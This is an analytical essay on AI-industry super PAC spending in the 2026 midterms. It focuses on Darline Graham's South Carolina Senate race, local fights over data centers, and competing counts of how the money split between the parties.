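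Her answer was more careful than the one she had given two weeks earlier. "We have to have data centers because we can't let China win," she said, according to the transcript published with SCETV's *Special US Senate Runoff Debate Recap* (2026). But she also wanted rules to protect the environment, and wanted companies to build their own water and power supplies or subsidize utilities so that rates would fall. She said communities "should decide".

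Norman accused her of changing her position, and the audience applauded. She replied, "I just said I'm for data centers," and added that she had also said communities had to be involved. Norman had a point, since the remarks Powell quoted from the first debate didn't mention local control. But she had wanted companies to supply their own power from the start, so she was adding a second condition to her support, not withdrawing it.

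Later quotations of her remarks left out these conditions. Annie Andrews, the Democratic nominee, put "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers" on a campaign website, *Data Center Darline* (2026). Both quotations match the SCETV transcript, though the second stops just before the word "but".

Norman himself was less friendly to the industry. He cited the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution doesn't give the federal government, and said communities should consider how a data center would affect their water, electricity and home values. He also opposed tax incentives for the companies, saying they'd "had a free ride".

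The two candidates' views on AI were close. Norman agreed that it was too powerful to leave its regulation to the companies. Graham said that AI was "definitely out of control", that it had hacked into businesses, and that there had to be "some federal bans". She said she was "personally very scared of A.I."

That is an odd speech for a candidate who was about to become a pro-AI network's largest beneficiary. The network may have cared more about who she thought should make the rules. Graham wanted Washington to act and had promised to follow Trump's lead. A senator who starts from states' rights, as Norman did, would be hard to persuade to support a federal law that overrides state ones. Graham also supported building data centers, with conditions that many companies could accept.

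### "Why did you take that money?"

The day after the debate, a voter at a campaign event asked Graham about roughly $500,000 from a group aligned with AI data centers. *Darline Graham fumbles again over $500K donation from politically toxic group* (2026), from the liberal news site Raw Story, doesn't name the group, but it was almost certainly American Mission, the network's Republican arm, which had supported her brother in the spring.

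Citation Needed lists American Mission's spending on Darline Graham under the runoff and the general election, and lists none for the first round. The network therefore waited until only two Republicans remained and then supported the one Trump had endorsed, much as it had in Georgia in March. Citation Needed's total of $1,194,965 by early October doesn't separate the runoff from the general election, so American Mission may have spent more than $500,000 before 25 August.

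The voter asked why Graham "took that money". She first said that data centers should be subject to local control and asked whether he wanted China to lead in AI. When he pressed her, she asked if he knew how PAC contributions worked, and he said he did. She told him she had "no control over the PAC money coming in or how it is spent". When he persisted, she moved on to someone else.

Her answer was correct for a super PAC, which may not give money to a campaign or let the campaign direct its spending. Raw Story called the $500,000 a donation that her campaign could have refused, which is wrong if the money was an independent expenditure. Raw Story's account offers no evidence that the campaign and the super PAC coordinated.

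But "PAC money" includes contributions from ordinary PACs, which can give limited amounts directly to a campaign. The campaign is free to turn them down. Direct contributions from the technology industry were a very small part of this Senate race. Citation Needed counts about $55,000, including $51,500 to Lindsey Graham from Palantir, Microsoft, Anduril and one other company, or their executives.

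In her reply, Graham also avoided the question the voter seemed to be asking, which was whether she owed the industry anything. She could have said publicly that she didn't want the group's help. The group could have ignored her, but voters would have learned where she stood. And a super PAC doesn't need to talk privately with a candidate to learn her views on data centers when she has already explained them on television.

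### How the AI money compared with the rest

Trump did more for Graham than for other candidates he had endorsed in the midterms. He held a rally for her in Myrtle Beach on 21 August and two telephone rallies, the second sponsored by a pro-Graham super PAC. McMaster endorsed her on the day of the Myrtle Beach rally. Fry, who had beaten her in the first round in the county around Myrtle Beach, was already supporting her.

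On 24 August, the day before the runoff, Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., reported spending $827,711 on text messages and phone calls for Graham. It was the group's largest independent expenditure of the year up to then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump super PAC pours $828,000 into South Carolina to boost Graham Nordone* (2026). MAGA Inc. had more than $400 million at the end of July and had spent very little of it on the midterms.

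MAGA Inc. spent about two-thirds more than the $500,000 the voter had asked about. Security is Strength also spent more than $500,000 on ads in the first round alone, and Palmetto Action spent nearly as much. The four sums add up to about $2.6 million in outside support, and the AI money was a little under a fifth of that. The true share was probably smaller, because the total leaves out whatever the two Graham-linked super PACs spent in the runoff.

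The $500,000 equaled about a tenth of the ad spending in the runoff and a twentieth of the ad spending across both rounds. AdImpact counted more than $5 million in runoff ads for Graham and Norman combined, according to Axios' *Darline Graham wins South Carolina GOP Senate runoff* (2026). The $4.7 million from the first round brings the total to almost $10 million. The comparison is inexact because a super PAC's reported spending can include costs that AdImpact doesn't count.

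*Follow the Money*, a post by Senate Conservatives, which backed Norman, listed the groups paying for ads against him: the two Graham-linked super PACs, the NRSC and a super PAC funded by the green energy industry. That super PAC was targeting Freedom Caucus members who had pushed to phase out tax credits for renewable energy. The post didn't mention AI money, but it appeared early in the runoff, when American Mission may not have started spending yet.

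The same post cited a poll that had Norman ahead by 12 points, but Graham won the runoff 52% to 48%. Her margin was nearly 20,000 votes, according to Deseret News' *Darline Graham wins Republican nomination to replace brother in Senate* (2026). In a race that close, $500,000 could have affected the result, but so could many other things that happened in those two weeks.

Nir and Singer (2026), in the elections newsletter *Morning Digest*, credited Trump's endorsement and heavy outside spending, which they said were together "just enough". In SCETV's *Special US Senate Republican Runoff Election Recap* (2026), Rob Godfrey, a Republican strategist who has worked for McMaster, pointed to the Trump rally, MAGA Inc.'s texts and calls, Fry's endorsement and strong results along the coast. He didn't mention the AI money. He said only that Trump had "made a difference" and that nobody could know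 whether it was decisive.

Norman, conceding in Rock Hill, had a shorter explanation. "The President got involved," he told his supporters, who booed.

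## Data centers become a campaign issue, September and October 2026

Graham won her runoff as a supporter of data centers while counties in South Carolina were pausing new ones. Thirteen of the state's 46 counties enacted moratoriums between January and the end of September, six of them in September, according to OToole's *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (2026). At least two more were considering one.

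Data centers are warehouse-like buildings full of computers, and many of the newest train and run AI models. South Carolina didn't have many. The Washington Examiner's *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (2026) cites an estimate of 44, compared with 398 in Virginia and 296 in Texas. But developers liked the state's tax incentives, available land and growing energy supply, so much of the argument was about data centers that hadn't been built yet.

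The dispute also crossed party lines. Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress then running for governor, had called in May for a one-year statewide moratorium on new data centers. "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid," she said in a statement from her office, *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026). She repeated the call in July, after CNBC ranked the state among the ten best placed to win AI data center deals.

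### What people objected to

Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed building a data center in their area. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in June, 77% were concerned about data centers raising electricity costs. Two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would oppose a data center in their community, according to *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026), an NPR report carried by MPR News.

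People tend to express more opposition when asked about "your area" than about a national policy, because they object to plenty of things nearby that they accept elsewhere. The polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over a data center. When Blue Rose Research asked about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance. Still, a local data center that might raise the power bill is a more concrete worry than AI in general, and if half of Republicans would oppose one, a Republican candidate can't dismiss the subject as a Democratic complaint.

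Darrell West, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, thinks opposition to data centers also reflects wider worries about AI. He told NPR for *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026) that people "no longer have control over the technology", and that some fear AI will take their jobs or wipe out humanity. County councils can refuse building permits, but they can't do much about those fears.

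The more ordinary objections concern power bills, water, land and tax breaks. Power bills affect the most people, including those who live nowhere near a data center. The Data Center Coalition, the industry's largest trade association, says in its advertising that data centers "are paying their own energy costs". Mike Jacobs, an energy analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy nonprofit, disputed this in Moore's *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers* (2026). He said that in most cases brought to regulators, the companies weren't paying for the construction of new power plants, and that some transmission agreements pushed costs onto all consumers.

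The two claims are partly about different costs. A data center can pay for all the electricity it uses while the utility spreads the cost of new plants and power lines over all its customers. Whether other customers' bills rise depends on how state regulators divide those costs, which is hard to explain in a 30-second ad.

Tax breaks are easier to attack because data centers employ few people once they are running. In Hillsboro, Oregon, the 11 largest data centers owned by technology companies will save an average of $294,000 in property tax this year for each full-time employee. The figure comes from The Oregonian/OregonLive, as cited in OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026).

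Supporters point to construction jobs, local revenue and competition with China. In *Data centers can bring opportunities and revenue to South Carolina* (2026), Ernest Andrade, who runs the technology development group Charleston Digital, cited multibillion-dollar investments, Google's arrival in Berkeley County in 2007 and growth of more than 10,000% in the Charleston region's high-wage tech industry since 2001. That growth figure covers the whole industry, which must have started from a tiny base, so it is weak evidence about data centers.

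President Trump made the same case more bluntly. At the end of August he posted that the only reason for communities not to want data centers was "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) described frustration and confusion among his followers. The post probably didn't help Graham much, since she had promised to be "100% behind" his agenda.

### The Spartanburg project

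In Spartanburg, in the northwest of the state, the investment firm NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara Holdings were developing a $2.8 billion data center. State regulators ruled that the project was not subject to the rules for public power plants. Residents went to court, arguing that the development had moved ahead without a meaningful public review. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, featured the dispute on her campaign's website, *Data Center Darline*, with an SC Daily Gazette headline about the ruling.

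The case points to a problem with the compromise many politicians had settled on. A Republican operative told NPR that the most popular answer the party had seen was to allow data centers "as long as they pay for their own energy". Graham had similarly said in August that companies should build their own power supply. That could protect other customers from higher bills. But if a company's own plant avoids the review that a utility's plant would face, the neighbors lose one of their chances to object.

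At a packed hearing in Millersport, Ohio, residents complained about the fumes they expected from a new gas-fired plant, Signal Ohio reported in *Data centers are animating Ohio politics*. Technology companies were increasingly turning to such plants so that data centers wouldn't drive up electricity costs.

### Ads against data centers

NPR used AdImpact's data to count ads that mentioned data centers in the 2026 races for governor, House and Senate. There were a handful in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. By then, campaigns and outside groups had spent over $45 million on them, including more than $22 million supporting Republicans and more than $21 million supporting Democrats.

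MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers*, which also relies on AdImpact, gives a very different split of 73% Democratic and 26% Republican. The two counts can't cover the same ads, because NPR's includes over $2.5 million from a Florida group supporting the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. The group isn't on the list of top advertisers in AdImpact's *2026 ad messaging snapshot*, though it spent more than any of them.

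NPR's near-even split also makes the two parties look more alike than they were. More than half of the Republican money went to Georgia. Most of the ads in the governor's race there attacked Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones, who lost a Republican runoff in June. Democrats ran more distinct ads than Republicans, 127 to 67, and ran them in more states.

Both parties mostly campaigned against data centers. In Wisconsin, the Republican nominee for governor, Tom Tiffany, called his opponent "data center David Crowley", while a group supporting Crowley promised that he would stop data centers from making energy bills "skyrocket". In Wyoming, Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers" and calling for a federal ban, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). MediaPost found one positive ad about data centers, from a Texas infrastructure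 group supporting Governor Greg Abbott.

Only about $5.3 million of the spending was on Senate races, compared with $32 million on races for governor. West told NPR this was because the federal government has almost no role in permitting new data centers. Senators can vote on taxes, energy law or a national moratorium, but they don't decide whether a data center can be built on a particular field in Spartanburg. Ohio was the main exception to this spending pattern before September, and South Carolina became another.

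### The Husted memo

Republican Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was running against former senator Sherrod Brown, a Democrat whose defeat in 2024 had helped establish the reputation of the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake. Brown spent millions over the summer on ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". According to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*, Husted had called data centers a tremendous economic opportunity and supported tax breaks for them as lieutenant governor.

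Brown had celebrated Amazon's data center investments in central Ohio a decade earlier, according to WYSU's *Ohio's US Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (2026). He held back from the issue until July, partly because construction unions, which usually support Democrats, wanted the work. That month Husted backed legislation to make data centers pay for their own electricity and said this was consistent with what he had always believed.

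In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) sent AI companies a private memo headed "Ohio Data Center Risk". Axios' *GOP issues stark warning to AI companies* (2026) first reported the memo on 19 August, and Signal Ohio obtained a copy separately. The committee called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck" and told the companies to repair their "toxic brand". It said they should explain "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", because politicians couldn't do it for them. It warned that if Husted lost and data centers were blamed, politicians elsewhere "will not go near the next one".

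The NRSC was telling the industry that politicians might come to think they could lose their seats for supporting it, which was the reverse of the Fairshake method.

The memo is better evidence of alarm among Republicans than of what was moving voters in Ohio. The NRSC wanted the companies to spend money on the problem, and it had an incentive to blame data centers for a difficult race. It described the contest as a dead heat, while two Fox News polls had Brown ahead by eight points. Neither the NRSC's numbers nor Fox's can separate the effect of data centers from everything else voters disliked about Husted or liked about Brown.

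### The industry's campaign

By the start of October, at least five industry organizations with similar names were defending data centers. The table draws on Moore, CoStar's *Developers, tech billionaires seek to turn tide of data center resistance* and Cawley's *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (2026).

| Group | Who is behind it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| America Connects | Data Center Coalition | Runs local ad campaigns in eight states, under names such as Virginia Connects |
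| Build American AI | The Leading the Future network | Pays for ads, organizing and research on AI policy and data centers |
| Building the Future | Build American AI | Supports and opposes candidates, as a super PAC |
| Infrastructure for America | Compass, Digital Realty, Vantage and Blackstone's QTS, all data center developers | Tries to improve public opinion of data centers |
| American Infrastructure Alliance | OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank | Lobbies to stop states from blocking data centers |

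Of the five groups, only Building the Future exists to spend money on candidates. Ads from the other four that only praise data centers don't appear in the FEC's records of independent expenditures. The industry therefore spent more on promoting data centers in the autumn than any count of election money shows, though outsiders can't say how much more.

Build American AI was the group most closely tied to the elections. The Leading the Future network set it up in October 2025 as a nonprofit to run issue ads, mainly to promote federal rules for AI over state ones. Its director, Nathan Leamer, used to work at Targeted Victory, the consulting firm of the network's co-leader Zac Moffatt. On 31 August 2026 the group announced it would defend data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It had about $50 million in cash, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in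 battleground states* (2026). That cash could account for much of the gap between the more than $140 million the network said it had raised and the $75 million in its main super PAC's filings.

The group planned to spend millions of dollars on the campaign, which argued that America should build what it needed to lead in AI while protecting families, communities and the environment. It named Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models. Texas was a surprising choice because Abbott had just paused new grid approvals pending an audit. But he had also told companies to pay for their own infrastructure. Build American AI called that the right balance, evidently because the industry preferred paying more to not building.

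Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on online ads to collect sign-ups. At about a dollar per name, the list is weaker evidence of grassroots support than a standing-room-only hearing in Millersport, though paying to recruit supporters is common in politics and the people on the list did sign up.

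### Building the Future

Build American AI announced its new super PAC, Building the Future, on the same day as the data center campaign. The super PAC would support Republicans and Democrats in state and federal races, but the group told Axios that it was focusing on issues rather than races for now. CoStar listed Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale among its supporters. All three were already associated with the network, although Brockman had said in June that he didn't plan to donate again. The super PAC had reported no donations by the end of September, so its early filings don't show whose money it used.

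It began running ads in mid-October and reserved $1.5 million of airtime to support Graham. By 1 December, Transformer's tracker showed $2.51 million in independent expenditures, all for her. American Mission's spending brought the total to $4.5 million by Newsweek's count, making her the pro-AI groups' largest beneficiary.

The super PAC that was launched alongside a campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin reported spending nothing on federal candidates in those states, including Husted, the Ohio senator whose troubles had prompted the NRSC's warning. Build American AI's issue ads in Ohio may have helped him indirectly, but the super PAC's support went to South Carolina.

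Graham was arguably a better investment than Husted. Brown had made Husted's record on data centers the center of his campaign, and Husted was trying to move away from it. Graham had no such record and was running in a state that Trump had carried by about 18 points in 2024. The conditions she set in the August runoff debate, that companies should cover their own costs and communities should have a say, were very close to Build American AI's message. The network may simply have seen a tight race that it could help win.

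### Andrews and Graham

Annie Andrews, a pediatrician who had lost a House race to Mace in 2022, proposed a two-year moratorium on data centers, twice as long as the one Mace had wanted for the state. Graham argued for local control and against moratoriums.

Her position makes sense as an objection to a national moratorium, which would stop construction even in counties that wanted it. It's harder to apply to the thirteen counties that had imposed their own moratoriums. Those are local decisions, and a candidate who wants communities to decide has to accept them even though the industry dislikes them.

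The network's donors want Congress to override state laws on AI, while its data center campaign promised communities a choice. These aims are compatible, because a federal law on AI models needn't affect zoning or water permits. But voters who had heard that Congress should override their state's AI laws had some reason to doubt that their county would keep the final say over data center construction.

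Andrews's campaign launched a website called *Data Center Darline* in September, with a video, a donation button and a section headed "Follow the money". The site said that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million on Graham and named Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors. This was accurate. American Mission's reported total was about $1.2 million by early October, and the site correctly described the money as spent on Graham rather than given to her. The campaign also called her the industry's "puppet", which went well beyond the evidence.

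The site's largest figure has much weaker support. The site said that one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill giving data centers nearly $70 billion in tax breaks. One of the articles it linked to was about Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill", but that became law in July 2025, a year before Graham took her seat, so she couldn't have voted for it. The site's passage doesn't name a later bill.

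The pro-Graham ads never mentioned data centers. American Mission had also left AI out of most of its primary advertising, but the omission is odder for Building the Future, which the tracker Citation Needed describes as the network's pro-data center arm. The super PAC was created during the NRSC's effort to get the industry to explain why a community should want a data center. Avoiding the subject in South Carolina was probably sound advertising, given the polls, but it left the argument about data centers to Andrews.

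The network's spending also gave Andrews more campaign material. Most of the money for Graham arrived after Andrews had begun campaigning against it, and the figure on her website became more outdated with each new filing. Alex Bores had used the network's spending the same way in New York, although in his case the network was spending against him, not in support of Graham.

Graham got more help in the autumn from the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans, than from the AI groups. The fund put $5 million into the race, about twice what Building the Future spent. Republicans don't normally need that much money to hold a Senate seat in South Carolina, but one poll had Graham and Andrews tied at 48%.

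## What Newsweek counted in October 2026

A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed Graham and Andrews tied at 48%. Two days later, Newsweek published its count of AI money in the midterms. Rouhandeh, the magazine's national political correspondent, opened with Graham and the nickname "Data Center Darline", and used her as the main example of where the industry's money was going and why.

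### Money from the AI boosters

Rouhandeh used FEC filings and divided the groups spending on congressional candidates into AI boosters and AI skeptics. The boosters had spent more than $29 million during the election cycle, with $18.5 million going to support Republicans and $11 million to support Democrats. The $4.5 million for Graham was over three times the amount spent on any other candidate. By this count, Representative Ritchie Torres of New York was the only Democrat above $1 million, although Think Big's filings show more than that for both Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois.

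The total covers only direct spending on candidates. Rouhandeh thought it was probably "the tip of the iceberg" because it leaves out 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, had about $50 million in cash at the end of August, more than Newsweek's total.

The count covers only Congress, so it also leaves out state races. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) mentions that the network also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican running for governor of Florida. The state legislators the network endorsed in May were all Republicans too, so a count that included state races would probably lean further toward Republicans.

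Newsweek's largest omission in the congressional races seems to be the $8.2 million that Think Big spent attacking Alex Bores. The $11 million for Democrats can't include that money, because the network's support for Democrats comes to nearly $11 million without it. Newsweek's party figures are therefore most useful as a measure of whom the industry supported.

### Money from the AI skeptics

The AI-skeptic groups had spent $21 million, about 70% as much as the boosters, and they used it differently. They spent $11 million supporting candidates and nearly $10 million opposing them. About $9 million of the opposition money targeted Republicans, and less than $1 million targeted Democrats.

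Rouhandeh doesn't divide the $11 million in support by party, so the article doesn't show whether the skeptics favored one party overall. Only two candidates had received more than $1 million in support from them: Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Carlos De La Cruz Jr., a Texas Republican. Bores must be missing from this count as well, since the Public First network spent about $13.1 million on him, more than the entire $11 million Newsweek found.

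The skeptics spent about one dollar attacking Republicans for every two the boosters spent supporting them, which makes the industry's help for Republicans look smaller. But the two sides mostly spent on different people. The boosters spent the most supporting Graham, while the skeptics' main target was Senator Jon Husted of Ohio.

Husted was a slightly odd choice if the skeptics wanted to punish the industry's strongest supporters. He had become less enthusiastic about data centers and was sponsoring the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill meant to keep other customers from paying for the centers' grid upgrades. Newsweek called his record on data centers mixed and rated it 3.2 out of 5, below his party's average.

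Husted was also 2.6 points behind Sherrod Brown in RealClear's polling average. The skeptics seem to have weighed his chance of losing at least as heavily as his record, since an attack on a stronger supporter of the industry in a safe seat would have been unlikely to remove anyone from Congress.

### How much of the tilt is Graham

Newsweek's two party figures add up to $29.5 million. Republicans have 63% of that and Democrats 37%, so the partisan tilt, the difference between the two shares, is about 25 points. The $4.5 million behind Graham is 15% of the total and 24% of the Republican part. The table shows the tilt with that money excluded.

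| Candidates included | Republicans | Democrats | Republican share | Partisan tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $18.5 million | $11 million | 63% | 25 points |
| All except Graham | $14 million | $11 million | 56% | 12 points |
| All except Graham and Torres | $14 million | $9.9 million | 59% | 17 points |

Removing only the largest Republican beneficiary would shrink any tilt toward Republicans, so the last row also removes Torres, a Democrat on whom Think Big spent $1.12 million. The remaining tilt is still smaller than the one Newsweek reported.

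Republicans received $7.5 million more than Democrats, and the $4.5 million behind Senator Darline Graham accounts for 60% of the difference. The remaining $3 million shows a real preference for Republicans, but a mild one for an industry whose main political ally was a Republican president.

The Republican share of the network's supportive spending was also 56% in early July, before Lindsey Graham died. Republicans received 74% of the supportive spending that followed, with $9.5 million compared with $3.4 million for Democrats. But $4.8 million of the Republican money went to Darline Graham, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Without that money, the Republican share was 58%, close to the July figure.

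Apart from Graham's Senate race, the network divided its money between the parties in the autumn much as it had in the spring. The tilt consists of a modest, steady preference for Republicans and a very large sum for Graham, and the two may have different causes.

### The AI Policy Scores

In September, Newsweek gave members of Congress an AI Policy Score from one (skeptic) to five (booster). The scores covered safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from Newsroom America, reports that Newsweek scored 537 members based on their votes, the bills they sponsored and their public statements.

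Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that data centers were the only one of the five subjects on which party predicted a member's position. Republicans averaged 3.64, which Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", and Democrats averaged 1.97, or "Lean Skeptic". Both parties were boosters on national security, where the main question is competition with China, with Republicans averaging 4.4 and Democrats 3.9.

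Congress has held few votes on data centers, and the decision to build one is mostly local, so the data center scores probably depend a lot on what members said. In 2026, politicians were changing their statements from month to month. The average of 3.64 also combines opposing views, since some Republicans wanted to build quickly and others were campaigning on a ban.

Torres had an overall score of 3.4, leaning booster, which makes him a sensible Democrat for the industry to support. Graham had no score because she had joined the Senate only in July and had not built up a record. Rouhandeh relied instead on her call for new data centers in the first August debate, but left out her condition about who should supply the power.

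Graham was not the only candidate without a score. Most of the Republicans American Mission supported in the primaries had never served in Congress, so Newsweek had nothing to rate. The scores describe the two parties in the outgoing Congress, but much of the network's Republican money went to people hoping to join the next one. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the money followed a candidate's record.

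Anusha Mathur, an assistant editor at NOTUS, did a similar count and found a much sharper split. Mathur collected statements and bills on AI and classified 256 members as generally positive toward it, generally critical, or mixed. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the opposite view from most of their colleagues.

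Mathur's results differ from Newsweek's partly because the two asked different questions. Newsweek scored subjects separately, and a Democrat who worries about chatbots and power bills can still want to beat China. Mathur tried to measure each member's general attitude and found enough material for only about half of Congress. Members with strong opinions are more likely to have expressed them, so Mathur's method may exaggerate the split.

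Mathur called the sorting "inherently subjective" and emailed every member to check it. A dozen Democrats were moved out of the critical category after their offices objected that the label was too simple. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member listed as very positive rather than mixed. Democrats were evidently less comfortable being labeled opponents of AI than Republicans were being labeled supporters.

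### Why Republicans got more

The simplest explanation for the tilt is that more Republicans agreed with the industry. The donors most wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws, and its most powerful supporters were Republicans. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC in July that this would be "the foundation of anything we do". The Leading the Future network's mission statement mentions no party. As quoted by Michigan Public, it commits the network to fighting policies that hold back innovation, let China take the lead in AI or delay the technology's benefits, along with the people who support those policies.

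Some Democrats were open to a national standard. Ted Lieu, who co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He pointed out that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal minimum standard for privacy. These Democrats were asking for more in exchange for overriding state laws, which is a worse deal for the industry.

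Mathur's percentages work out at roughly 80 Republicans and at most 20 Democrats who were positive about AI. Republicans were therefore about four-fifths of those who were positive about AI, but they got only 63% of the money, or 56% without Graham. The comparison is rough, since many of the candidates weren't in Congress, but it suggests the network spent more on Democrats than their views alone would explain.

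The industry had reason to court Democrats, because friendly ones are harder to replace and undecided ones may be open to persuasion. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI groups' money "obviously affects members of Congress", and Mathur saw fundraising as one reason Democrats hadn't fully taken up the fight against AI. For the industry, keeping a lukewarm Democrat from becoming hostile may be worth as much as electing another Republican who would have voted its way anyway.

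Another explanation is that Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress throughout the campaign, so they decided which AI bills would get a vote. The Campaign Legal Center describes the industry as spending heavily on Trump's incoming administration from late 2024, starting with his inauguration, then turning to Congress once it had gained influence over policy. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) also reported that the cycle's largest donors overwhelmingly backed Republicans, a stronger tilt than the 63% share, and that much of the money came from AI, cryptocurrency and online gambling interests.

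The network's autumn spending favored Republicans slightly more than before, even excluding the money for Graham, and far more with it included. Yet Democrats' chances were improving. On 29 September, Sabato's Crystal Ball, an election forecaster, shifted its ratings of 11 House races in their favor. A group that only wanted to be on good terms with whoever was in charge should have moved toward Democrats.

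The Campaign Legal Center says the congressional spending went to sympathetic candidates "regardless of political affiliation", and doesn't claim that the industry preferred the party in power. Republican control of government explains the early gifts to Trump well enough, and it helps explain why the network wanted good relations with Republican leaders. It accounts less convincingly for where the money went in October.

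By March, 35 Republicans and 21 Democrats in the House had said they would not seek re-election, according to Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. Republicans had 62.5% of these open seats, almost exactly their share of Newsweek's total. Open seats suited American Mission because a newcomer to a crowded primary needs advertising more than an incumbent does, and might be grateful to the group that paid for it.

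Fox News described a typical set of these races in the spring, when the super PAC network pledged $1.5 million to Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. All three candidates had primary challengers in reliably Republican districts.

The match between 62.5% and 63% is still largely a coincidence. Think Big mostly helped sitting or former members of Congress, so the number of Democratic retirements had little to do with its choices. Nearly a quarter of the Republican total went to Graham, whose seat came open because her brother died, months after Ballotpedia's count. The number of open seats explains why American Mission had so many primaries to choose from, but not why Think Big spent so little after July, when the network still had money to give it.

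### Newsweek's explanation and the Intercept's count

Rouhandeh explained the money differently, at least in Graham's case. Rouhandeh argued that Graham was no outstanding champion of AI and that the money reflected "an industry desperate to maintain allies in an increasingly hostile climate". Trump had tied his economic program, and with it congressional Republicans, to AI. In a CNN poll in September, more than 75% of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. If the public was turning against the industry and blaming Republicans, the industry would have reason to spend late in the campaign to save them.

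Sledge's analysis for The Intercept, published the day before, makes such a rush seem unlikely. Sledge used FEC records to track direct spending by both AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, and independent race ratings to identify competitive contests. The networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and only 5% of all their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

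According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Graham's race was the only one Leading the Future spent on that the analytics site FiftyPlusOne rated as competitive. It accounted for 31% of the network's general-election spending, or about $2.3 million.

Graham was an unusual case. The two networks spent $59.2 million on the primaries and general election, and 5% of that is about $3 million. Graham accounts for roughly three-quarters of it. The other $5.1 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election went to candidates in races that weren't close.

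The 5% figure slightly understates the networks' willingness to spend on contested races, because the total includes $21.3 million spent on the Bores primary. Without that primary, the contested share rises to about 8%. The analysis also stopped eight days before the election. Newsweek's $4.5 million for Graham, which includes her August runoff, is much more than the $2.3 million that Sledge's figures imply for the general election by 26 October. But later spending didn't change the overall pattern. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million on the general election, still mostly on safe seats, according to WIRED, as cited by Stan.

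The network had reported $34 million in cash across its committees, so it had money to spend on endangered Republicans, and there were plenty of them. One possible explanation is that its help had become a liability. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had help from an AI super PAC.

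That poll deserves some suspicion because the Guardrails Alliance, which was spending against Leading the Future's candidates, commissioned it, and because people readily tell pollsters that they dislike special-interest money. A voter who has already settled on a Republican may not switch to a Democrat over who paid for an ad. But even if the network doubted the three-quarters figure, it could have worried that a large, visible purchase in Ohio would give Brown material for another ad.

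Most of the networks' primary money went to contests where the outcome was in doubt, as Sledge notes, but they avoided close races between a Republican and a Democrat. A group that wants friends in both parties has good reason to do that. Helping one party take a seat from the other antagonizes people who may run the next Congress, while supporting a Republican against another Republican offends far fewer people.

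Super PACs can also benefit from spending on safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes the cryptocurrency super PACs as spreading fairly small sums over races their candidates were certain to win, which rewards loyalty and improves the groups' success rates. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that the AI groups' goal "may just be to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members who can stop a bill can be as valuable as members who can pass one.

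Newsweek's explanation could still be right if the rescue effort was in Build American AI's issue ads, which the filings don't cover. A spokesperson for Public First told Sledge that its rival was "going dark". That description comes from a competitor, who also claimed in the same remark that the network's biggest backers were leaving. There's no way to tell how much the issue ads had to do with protecting anyone's seat.

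### Graham as pattern and exception

When the network first backed Graham, she was an ordinary choice, a Trump-endorsed candidate in a Republican runoff. During the runoff, a voter asked her about roughly $500,000 of the network's spending, which was less than it had spent on Clay Fuller, Aaron Flint or Chris Gober. Even the $1.2 million it had reported spending on her by early October was similar to what it had spent on each of Torres, Bean and Jackson.

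After Graham's race stopped being safe, the network increased its spending, mostly through Building the Future's ads. By the end of October, Newsweek was describing the seat as normally safe for Republicans but in trouble. Government That Works PAC, which was supporting Democratic Senate campaigns, was claiming in an ad that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". The increased spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network worried its support had become a liability.

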